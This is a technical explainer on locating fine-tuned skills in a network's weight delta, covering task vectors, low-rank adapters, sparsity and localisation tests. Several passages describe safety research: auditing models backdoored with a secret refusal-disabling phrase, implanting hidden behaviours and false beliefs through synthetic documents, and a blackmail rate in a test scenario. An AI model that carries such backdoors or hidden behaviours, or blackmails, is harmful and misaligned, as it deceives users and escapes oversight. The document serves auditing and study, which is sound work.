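# Finding a newly learned skill in a neural network's weights: task vectors, low-rank updates and sparse subnetworks

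## What a weight delta is and what it would mean to find a skill in it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. The weight delta is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before. Researchers inspect it to learn whether a new skill is located in a particular part of the network and, if so, where.

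*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of about seven billion weights, which handles both images and text, only on the game Snake, played on a flat ten-by-ten board. The model's accuracy on arithmetic questions about pictures of three-dimensional blocks rose from 54.9% to 82.6%. When the researchers rewarded random moves instead of good ones, accuracy barely changed. So learning to play well changed something in the weights that also helps with blocks, and the question is which of the changes is responsible.

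### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a table of weights (a matrix) and passes the result on, usually after some simple further steps. The lists passed between layers, called activations, differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same. A layer with weight matrix W that receives the activation a computes Wa.

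The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which the weights get their values. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much smaller. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Snake training was RL, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format.

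Supervised fine-tuning and RL from human feedback alter the same weights that hold the model's earlier knowledge. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists among its misconceptions the idea that fine-tuning adds a thin layer over an unchanged core. A new skill is therefore not stored in separate weights that can be examined on their own.

### Three kinds of simplicity

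The weight delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. For a single matrix,

ΔW = W(after) − W(before).

A model has many such matrices, and if training changes all of them, the full weight delta has as many numbers as the model. For a model with seven billion weights, that is too many numbers for a person to read, so researchers look for a shorter description. They have called weight deltas simple in three senses.

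A weight delta may point in a reusable direction. Its entries, listed in order, form one long vector in a space with one axis per weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this vector a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is reusable if shortening it, subtracting it or adding it to another vector changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A weight delta may also have low rank, meaning that each of its matrices acts along only a few directions. Or it may be sparse, meaning that most weights did not change.

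These properties are independent of each other, as two small matrices show. Suppose fine-tuning had produced one of these as its ΔW:

```
I =  1 0 0 0        J =  1 1 1 1
     0 1 0 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 1 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 1             1 1 1 1
```

Sparsity is the share of weights that training left unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) uses this definition and counts changes below a threshold as zero. A weight delta equal to the 4×4 identity matrix I changes 4 of 16 weights, so its sparsity is 0.75, while one equal to the all-ones matrix J changes every weight and has sparsity 0.

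Rank gives the opposite order. Multiplying J by any activation (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) gives four outputs that all equal a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄. The result is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), so J has rank one. Multiplying I by an activation leaves it unchanged, so the result can be any four-dimensional vector. I therefore has rank four, the most a matrix of this size can have.

Singular values measure how much each direction counts. Any matrix splits into a sum of rank-one pieces, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, write out for the weight delta:

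ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is a unit vector in the input space and u₁ is a unit vector in the output space. The matrix maps v₁ to σ₁u₁, so the singular value σ₁ is the factor by which it stretches v₁. J needs only one piece, with u₁ = v₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and σ₁ = 4, since every entry is then 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. The matrix I has four singular values, all equal to 1.

The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank a lot. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of J makes the singular values 4.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which raises the rank from one to four even though the matrix does almost exactly what it did before. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, avoids this problem. It is about 1.00002 for the altered J and 4 for I.

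Rank and sparsity don't show whether a direction is reusable, so the only way to find out is to run the model. Flipping the sign of J leaves both unchanged, but in a real network it might make performance worse instead of better.

Low rank can also be something the trainer imposes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adapters, now a common way to fine-tune cheaply. They freeze the original matrix W₀, of d rows and k columns, and force the change to be a product of two thin matrices:

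W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank of BA cannot exceed r. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. J fits this form with r = 1, as a column of ones times a row of ones, while I needs r = 4 and saves nothing. In GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the side of an attention matrix is 12,288, so a full ΔW has about 151 million entries; with r = 2 the two thin matrices together have 49,152. That the resulting weight delta has low rank is then no discovery about the skill. The discovery, if there is one, is that the skill could be learned under the restriction.

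A weight delta can be sparse partly because of the number format. Developers train and release most large models in bf16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. This gives two to three significant decimal digits, and the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. A training update can therefore be too small to change the stored weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that rounding removes any single update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

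### Reasons for and against looking at weights

Researchers more often study a model by feeding it inputs and recording the activations, but this reveals a behaviour only if some input triggers it. Zhong and Raghunathan's main example is the backdoor, a secret phrase that someone has trained into a model to switch off its refusals. An auditor who does not know the phrase has no input containing it. Even a few examples may be too few. When they ran a standard statistical method on the activations of a backdoored model, it failed to separate the prompts containing the phrase from the rest when only ten of them were in the pool. An auditor can compute the weight delta by subtraction, without knowing the phrase or running any test inputs, and the delta contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

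Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that weight deltas are not generally interpretable as they stand, and that the training data that might explain them is often secret or too large to go through. They built 4,760 weight deltas, each of which made a model bring up one hidden topic after a secret code, and used 4,660 of them to train an adapter that makes a model name its own topic. On the 100 held-out deltas, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.38 for guessing the topic from the models' replies to twenty ordinary questions asked without the code. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless on weight deltas made from news stories, and vice versa. The deltas therefore contain information about what the model learned, but so far extracting it takes an adapter trained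 for that kind of delta.

The deeper objection is that a weight does nothing until an activation meets it. For one layer and one activation a, the change in output is

W(after)a − W(before)a = ΔW a.

If the activation is (1, −1, 0, 0), adding J to the weights does not change the output, because the entries sum to zero. This is true even though training altered all sixteen weights. If the entries of every activation in actual use sum to zero, J is a large weight delta with no effect. A tiny delta can have a large effect if it lies along a direction in which the activations are large. The effect of a layer's weight delta is harder to isolate further into the network, because the earlier layers have changed too. If the activation arriving at a layer has gone from a to a′, the change in output is ΔW a′ + W(before)(a′ − a), and the second term does not depend on that layer's weight delta.

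A large entry or singular value is therefore only a candidate. Zhong and Raghunathan take their directions from the weights alone, but then monitor the activations along those directions while the model runs, using ordinary chat data to calibrate what counts as normal.

### Four tests

A localisation claim is a claim that a skill depends on an identified part of the network, such as a set of weights, a direction or some layers. Four tests can provide evidence for or against such a claim.

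- Sufficiency: copy the part's fine-tuned weights into the original model and leave everything else as it was. Does the skill appear?
- Necessity: take the part out of the fine-tuned model. Does the skill disappear?
- Specificity: with the part taken out, do the model's other skills still work?
- Comparison with a random part: do the same things to a part of equal size chosen by chance. Is the effect clearly smaller?

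"Taking out" weights can mean restoring their pretrained values, which undoes only what fine-tuning did, or setting them to zero (pruning), which also destroys whatever pretraining had stored there.

An invented example shows how the tests come apart. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to write Roman numerals. Training happens to build the conversion twice over, once in a group of weights A and again in a group B. Both rely on a third group, C, which recognises digits. C dates from pretraining, and fine-tuning did not touch it. The accuracies might look like this:

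| Model | Roman numerals | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned | 95% | 90% |
| Original, with A copied in | 94% | 90% |
| Original, with a random part of A's size copied in | 3% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned, with A put back to its old values | 94% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned, with A and B both put back | 2% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned, with C set to zero | 1% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned, with a random part of C's size set to zero | 94% | 89% |

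A is sufficient but not necessary, because B performs the same function when A is removed. A researcher who ran only the removal test would wrongly dismiss A. C is necessary, and removing it does far more damage than removing the random part, but it is not specific to the numerals because its removal also ruins addition. C is also outside the weight delta, so a search for the new skill that uses only pruning can identify weights that never changed.

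Both situations occur in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found redundancy of the A-and-B kind in five small language models. They searched each model for the circuit behind a copying task, where a circuit is a set of connections between components that carries out a task. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, even across repeated searches on the same kind of words, but they were largely interchangeable in use. Finding one sufficient part is therefore weak evidence that it is where the skill sits.

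C has a well-known precedent in hardware. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games they tried. Removing others stopped only one game, but those transistors also did general jobs such as adding, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". A specificity test depends on which other skills are checked, and two other games were too few.

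Comparing with a random part guards against a test so easy that a part can pass it without being important. In one simulated nerve cord, *ApproxBrain* (2026) found that a nearly empty circuit was enough to reproduce most of the response, and that a careful search for the right neurons did no better than removing neurons at random. How the random part is chosen also matters. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) isolated 0.17% of the weights in a billion-weight language model (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) that by themselves predict the next word from the current one. Their random part had the same size and the same spread over the layers. Deleting it did almost nothing, while deleting the part they had found left the model repeating a single common word. This is strong evidence that the model needs that part, but little evidence that the part is specific to one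 skill, since deleting it ruined all of the model's text.

Researchers have applied strict versions of these tests to few published claims. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three tests to six known circuits: whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it eliminates the ability, and whether it is free of unnecessary connections. The two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none, although all four were far from random.

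## Task vectors: adding and subtracting skills

The simplest candidate for the part that holds a skill is the whole task vector, τ_A = θ_A − θ₀, where θ₀ and θ_A are the model's weights before and after fine-tuning on task A.

Ilharco and colleagues edited models by multiplying such a vector by a number λ and adding the result to the weights of a model with the same architecture. The sum θ₀ + λτ_A gives the original model when λ = 0 and the fine-tuned model when λ = 1, while a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. They chose λ by testing values on held-out data.

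Most of their experiments used CLIP, a family of models that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for pictures and captions that match. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts naming the possible classes, so it needs no new weights for a new task. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eight tasks, covering car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of satellite images.

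### Subtracting a skill

For each task, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the task vector from the original CLIP. They then measured accuracy on that task and on a control task, ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. These are the averages over the eight tasks for the largest of three CLIP models:

| Model | Target task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
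| Original minus the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Original plus a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained to get the target task wrong | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer, so the size of the change does not explain the drop from 64.8% to 19.0%. The ImageNet figure deserves less weight because the researchers chose the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy, so it could not fall much. Their finding is how far accuracy on the target task fell within that limit.

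However, subtraction does not erase the skill. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. To avoid the right answer so consistently, the model must still tell the digits apart to some extent. Subtraction also differs from the necessity test. Removing the whole task vector from the fine-tuned model only restores the original, whereas Ilharco and colleagues started from the original and moved further in the same direction. This damaged an ability that CLIP already had from pretraining.

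They got a similar result with text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic, and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The toxic share of a thousand generated texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector changed neither number. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. Subtracting the task vector lowered the toxic share from 3.7% to 2.5%, while subtracting a random vector lowered it to 3.2%, a difference of seven texts in a thousand.

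### Adding skills

Adding two of the eight vectors to CLIP produced one model that reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight vectors, the best model reached 91.2%. The largest CLIP model reaches about 69% of the specialists' accuracy before any editing, so adding the eight vectors gave a single model most of the improvement from eight separate training runs.

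Ilharco and colleagues also tried analogies. To improve a model on sketches of lions without using any, they combined three other vectors:

τ(sketched lion) = τ(sketched dog) + τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog).

In the actual experiment, each of the four groups contained many classes. The combined vector raised accuracy on the missing group by an average of 3.4 percentage points, about as much as a hundred labelled training examples would. The gains were smaller for judging whether reviews are positive. An analogy from Amazon to Yelp reviews raised a small language model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 88.6% to 89.9% and a large one's from 95.0% to 95.1%. Training the small model on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%.

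They suggested that addition may work because the vectors were typically at close to 90 degrees to each other. The angle between two vectors is usually measured by its cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors). The largest cosines were between related tasks, such as the three that involve reading digits and the two with satellite images.

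A cosine near zero is hard to interpret without a comparison, because two random directions in a space with millions of axes are almost always nearly orthogonal. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used RL to train two low-rank adapters for Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. One adapter was trained on easy tasks in a set of simulated apps, and the other on harder ones. The cosine between the two task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints from the same training run. The task vectors were therefore nearly orthogonal but shared a small component. Training produced this component, since the cosine rose from 0.002 after the first round to 0.103 after the ninth.

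### When addition works

A model with two weights can show what addition requires. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), and task B is to output 4 for the input (0, 1). Training on A gives τ_A = (3, 0), and training on B gives τ_B = (0, 4). With their sum (3, 4) as its weights, the model outputs 3 on A and 4 on B. Subtracting τ_A from the sum removes A and leaves B unchanged.

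If B's input changes to (1, 1) and its target stays at 4, the vector τ_B = (0, 4) still solves B and is still orthogonal to τ_A. But the sum (3, 4) now outputs 7 on B, because B's input also uses the first weight. The sum still solves A, so the interference affects only B. Ordinary training would find a different solution for B. Both entries of B's input are 1, so gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, moves both weights equally and stops at (2, 2). The sum is then (5, 2), which outputs 5 on A and 7 on B, both wrong.

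| B's input | τ_A | τ_B | Output on A (target 3) | Output on B (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | 5 | 7 |

The result therefore depends on whether one task's vector changes the output on the other task's inputs. The angle between the vectors is not enough to determine this, since it is the same in the first two rows.

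Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned this requirement into a general condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. The network is weight disentangled for the task vectors τ₁, …, τ_T if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T),

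where each function g_t is zero on every input outside task t, and g₀ is zero on every input that belongs to one of the tasks. On the inputs of task t, the network then behaves as if τ_t were the only vector added, and on all other inputs it behaves like the original. The first row of the table meets this condition and the other two do not. The condition says nothing about accuracy, because a network can keep two tasks apart and still be bad at both.

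To measure how far a real network departs from it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often adding another task's vector to the relevant one changed the model's answer. For CLIP, this happened rarely near the original weights and more often when they scaled the vectors beyond their trained length. This is consistent with the best λ usually being below 1.

#### The linear explanation

Researchers had proposed a simpler account, in which fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds to the change in a straight line:

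f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output on x responds to a small change in each weight. The functions of this straight-line form make up the tangent space of the network at θ₀. In this space, the effects of two vectors add up, as in the two-weight model.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting the ordinary task vectors into the straight-line approximation. If the linear part were all that mattered, adding eight skills should have worked about equally well there. It worked much worse, as the second row of this table shows:

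| Sum of eight task vectors | Smallest CLIP | Largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| In the real network | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| In the straight-line approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| In the approximation, with vectors trained there | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The linear explanation therefore fails for CLIP as people normally fine-tune it, but it is partly right. After the addition, the approximation kept more of its single-task accuracy than the real network did (81.9% compared with 76.5% for the smallest model), although it did the single tasks badly. When the researchers fine-tuned the approximation itself, they removed most of that weakness, and adding the task vectors worked better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

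They also repeated the addition with randomly initialized networks instead of pretrained ones. Fine-tuning the smallest of these random networks on single tasks gave an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Weight disentanglement therefore seems to come from pretraining.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) shows that weight disentanglement follows if a network uses separate internal features for separate tasks. The first version of the two-weight example is a simple case of this. The proof assumes the straight-line approximation, so it applies only roughly to ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP.

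A looser kind of linearity holds more widely. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the activations of two fine-tuned models with those of a third whose weights were a weighted average of theirs. If h(θ) stands for the activations at some layer, they found that

h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B)

for α between 0 and 1, in image classifiers and language models that started from the same pretrained weights. Averaging the weights does roughly the same as running both models and averaging their activations layer by layer. This does not contradict the failure of the straight-line approximation, which extrapolates from the gradient at the original weights, while Zhou and colleagues looked at points between two models that training had already reached. Nor does it guarantee a good result. On A's inputs,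 the average mixes A's activations with B's, and it helps only if B's do not drown out the right answer.

#### Where addition fails

Combining task vectors can damage some skills much more than others. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight language models that they had fine-tuned on different tasks. With task arithmetic on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 96.0% to 94.4%, while accuracy on a test about what pronouns refer to fell from 78.9% to 22.5%. Other merging methods failed on much the same tasks.

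When Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned models with five methods, the accuracy lost had no significant correlation with the cosine between task vectors or with three other measures of conflict between weights. *DivMerge* (2025), by contrast, also found cosines close to zero and takes them as a sign that the tasks will combine well. In Cao's tests, the loss did correlate significantly with the distance between the models' last-layer activations on the same inputs, for four of the five methods. With only 28 pairs, the tests could have missed a weak relation, but the activations were clearly the better guide. This fits the two-weight example, where the damage depended on B's input and the angle stayed the same.

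### A direction without a place

A task vector does well on the four tests, but it doesn't show which layer, matrix or group of weights the skill needs, because it is a direction through the space of all the weights. It is sufficient by definition, since adding all of it to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and it is necessary in the same trivial way. The specificity and random-vector results are real findings, as is the result that a vector keeps its effect when seven others are present.

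In the literature on weight disentanglement, "localised" describes which inputs a task vector affects. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) trained task vectors under a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other tasks. The penalty uses a precomputed summary from each task of how sensitive those outputs are to the weights, so nobody has to share training data. They report better "task localization", meaning that each vector affects the model only on its own task's inputs, though it could still alter every weight.

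Two skills can also occupy the same weights. In McClendon's experiment, about 65% of the weights that training had noticeably changed were common to both specialists. In those shared weights, the two changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the overlap comes from the method, since a low-rank adapter spreads its change over nearly the whole matrix whatever the skill. On a map of which weights changed, the two skills would have looked similar, even though the directions of change were almost unrelated. To tie a skill to particular weights, researchers have to run a different experiment, in which they copy only those weights into the original model.

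### Moving an update to another checkpoint

A task vector can be transferred from one model to another. According to *GIFT* (2026), researchers began in 2024 to subtract the weights of a base model, which has only been through pretraining, from those of its instruction-tuned version and add the difference to models adapted to other languages or subjects. Those models then followed instructions too. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) transferred weight differences from one version of a model to another and found that further training of the resulting model was often faster and led to better performance.

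Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, went in the opposite direction. They fitted an update on a base model and then added it to the model's post-trained version, the assistant that supervised fine-tuning and RL had made from the same base. If Δ is the update, the result is

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base),

which is ordinary task addition with post-training as the second task. They call this grafting, a word that elsewhere means copying selected weights; here they added the whole update.

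The updates came from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company reports, which describe a world in which the model has some hidden behaviour. Training an assistant directly on these documents has a side effect: the model also starts to believe in made-up things that the documents never mention. The researchers compared both routes for four behaviours in Qwen3-14B. All scores run from 0 to 100:

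| Model | Belief in the entities in the documents | Gap in belief between real and other made-up entities | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified assistant | 25.1 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| Assistant trained directly | 95.1 | 31.4 | 60.9 |
| Assistant plus update from the base model | 98.1 | 69.7 | 53.6 |

The added update installed the belief at least as well as direct training and did much less collateral damage. It produced the behaviour itself less strongly, especially in Llama-3.3-70B, where the behaviour score was 42.5 compared with 74.6 for direct training. Weaker learning does not account for the smaller damage. In a separate experiment with five false facts, Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training once it had installed the facts about as strongly as the added update. The gap between real and made-up entities was still larger for the added update, at 80.5 compared with 60.3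 for direct training.

The stage at which they fitted the update mattered. They used OLMo-3-32B, which has released checkpoints from every stage of training, to fit adapters before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and at later points, and tried each adapter on the other checkpoints. Only the adapter from before post-training left the model's unrelated beliefs and preferences largely intact, and it did so at every later stage. Updates fitted to a post-trained model can also transfer. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) trained two post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B to imitate a teacher model and added the resulting deltas to other versions, which gained most or all of the benefit of that training.

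A task vector's original length does not always work when the vector is added to another model. When Nutter and colleagues trained an assistant directly on conversations containing bad medical advice, it gave broadly harmful answers to unrelated questions 15.0% of the time. Adding the update from the base model to the assistant had almost no such effect at its trained strength (0.13%), but at three times that strength the rate was 15.8%, with answers still mostly coherent. Testing only λ = 1 would have led to the wrong conclusion that the direction did not contain the behaviour.

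Adding an update afterwards can also give a different result from training in the normal order. Training a 120-billion-weight model on documents about good values almost eliminated blackmail in a test scenario before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model blackmailed in 31.5% of runs, close to the 37% of a comparison model that was not trained on the documents. When the update from the document training was instead added after supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell to 1.2%. Supervised fine-tuning had evidently removed most of the documents' effect, and adding the vector at the end avoids this loss.

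### Do similar vectors mean related skills?

Ilharco and colleagues found the largest cosines between the task vectors of digit tasks and between those of satellite tasks. This suggests that comparing two task vectors could show whether the skills are related, without any test data. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, using games played in words, such as Taboo, Wordle and a game in which one player describes a grid of characters for another to draw.

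They treated each role in a game as a task and selected 15 tasks from nine games. For each task, they fine-tuned all the weights of a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 585 transcripts of successful play. Each of these specialists then played all 15 tasks, and the researchers recorded how much better or worse it did than the original model. In two-player games, a larger model took the other role.

They compared the weight deltas by their cosine and by a measure they call subspace overlap. This measure takes the five input directions of each ΔW with the largest singular values and computes how much the spaces they span overlap. If the columns of V_A and V_B are these directions, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of V_AᵀV_B, divided by five. It is 0 when every direction in one set is orthogonal to every direction in the other, and 1 when both sets span the same space.

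By this measure the deltas did reveal what the model had practised. Two roles in the same game had an average overlap of 0.406, two roles from different games 0.239, and random directions 0.0015. The same-game value was higher in every one of the 96 matrices they examined. But similar deltas did not mean that practising one task helped with the other:

| Task A | Task B | Cosine | Overlap | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
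|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a grid for drawing | Finding out whether two grids match | 0.129 | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
| Giving clues in Taboo | Guessing in Taboo | 0.074 | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |
| Describing a grid for drawing | Describing a grid for someone to pick out | 0.023 | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |

The two roles in Taboo have similar deltas, yet training on either made the model worse at the other. The pair with the least similar deltas has the largest gain in the table, but only in one direction. No symmetric measure can capture this difference, because measures like cosine similarity give the same value for A with B as for B with A. The second row of the two-weight example is also one-sided, where A's vector harms performance on B but B's vector doesn't affect A.

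The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Momentè and colleagues compared similarity with transfer for only five selected pairs out of a possible 105, and they didn't report a correlation across all the pairs. They tested on only 20 games per task, so one game can change a score by up to five points. They also studied only one small model. Three results of this kind are enough to show that similarity doesn't reliably predict transfer, but it could still predict it weakly.

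The same difficulty arises with activations. A function vector is a direction added to a model's activations to make it perform a task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared function vectors from different wordings of the same task and tested whether a vector from one wording worked on another. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between vectors explained at most an additional 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer success. On one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of vectors had high cosine similarity but failed to transfer. Cao and colleagues had more success with activations, but they compared what whole models computed on the same inputs, whereas function vectors are directions considered apart from that computation.

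### The same task in different models

The task vectors of two models with different architectures cannot be compared by cosine, because the models' weights do not match up. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, instead compared how fine-tuning changes the models' outputs. They fine-tuned the image part of six image–text models (CLIP and others built on the same principle) on the eight tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used.

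For each task, Park and Cho fixed a set of pictures and a set of short texts naming the classes. A model's affinity for a picture and a text is the cosine between the lists of numbers it produces for them. They recorded how much each affinity changed during fine-tuning and put the changes in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each text. The table has the same shape for every model, however many weights it has.

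Different models fine-tuned on the same task produced similar tables, with an average cosine of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks. Related tasks again had more similar tables. The cosine was 0.573 for the two satellite collections, above the average for the same task in different models, and −0.149 for cars and scenes.

Park and Cho suggest that the separate weight deltas are all shadows of one shared "platonic" task vector, but their results support a weaker claim. Any model that learns to recognise traffic signs has to move pictures of stop signs closer to the words "stop sign", so the labels alone produce some agreement between models. They estimate that the part of each table specific to one model is about as large as the part all models share.

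The common part is nevertheless enough to pass a skill on. Park and Cho took the table from one model and looked for an edit that would produce the same changes of affinity in another. The target model got the table, the unlabelled pictures and the class names, but no labels and none of the source model's weights. If W is the last matrix of its image part, the edited matrix is

W(new) = (I + αA)W,

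where I is the identity matrix, α sets the strength, and A is the matrix that best reproduces the table, found by a least-squares calculation without further training. Adding two tasks from two other models raised the target's accuracy on them by 18.1 and 11.6 percentage points, at a cost of about two points on a control task. That was 80% and 74% of the gain from tables that the researchers had measured on the target model itself and applied in the same way. Random tables of equal size transferred nothing.

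Park and Cho fine-tuned the whole image part of the source models, but in most of the target models they changed just one matrix at the very end. Much of a skill's effect can therefore be reproduced in a place that has no particular connection with where the source model learned it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of the skill's original location.

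## Fine-tuning in a few random directions: from RoBERTa to 13 parameters

A task vector has one entry for every weight in the model, but a model may be able to learn a skill by adjusting fewer numbers than that. Researchers can test this by limiting how many numbers training can adjust and finding the smallest limit at which the model still learns the skill.

### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method. Let θ₀ be the D starting weights of a network. Instead of adjusting all of them, they trained a short vector z of d numbers and computed the weights from it:

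θ = θ₀ + Pz.

P is a fixed matrix of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Each column is a random direction in the space of all the weights, and the matching entry of z sets how far the weights move in that direction. Since z starts at zero, training begins at θ₀. Nearly every weight changes during training, but the weights cannot change independently. With d = 1, for example, they can only move along one straight line.

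Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with a toy problem in which 1,000 weights fall into ten groups of a hundred. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Many solutions exist, because raising one weight and lowering another in the same group by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. There are 990 independent ways to move from one solution to another. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining 1,000 − 990 = 10, one for each required sum.

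Training in random directions gives the same answer. Let S be the 10 × 1,000 matrix that adds up each group, and t = (1, 2, …, 10) the required sums. The weights θ₀ + Pz meet the conditions if

SPz = t − Sθ₀.

These are ten equations with d unknowns. With nine random directions there is almost certainly no solution, and with ten there is almost certainly exactly one.

Real networks rarely reach zero error, so Li and colleagues counted a network as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They also tried 100%, but the measured dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as D. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions to recognise handwritten digits. Among 20 networks for this task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33. The extra weights in the larger networks mostly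 added ways to solve the same problem.

The measured number of directions is an upper bound, because better ones may exist. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took its directions from the path of an ordinary training run and needed about a tenth as many, but those directions, unlike random ones, already contain information about the solution. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured number also depends on the training algorithm and on how close to full performance a run must come to count as a success.

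### Starting from a pretrained language model

Li and colleagues trained their networks from random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) instead set θ₀ to the weights of a pretrained model. Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune hundreds of millions of weights.

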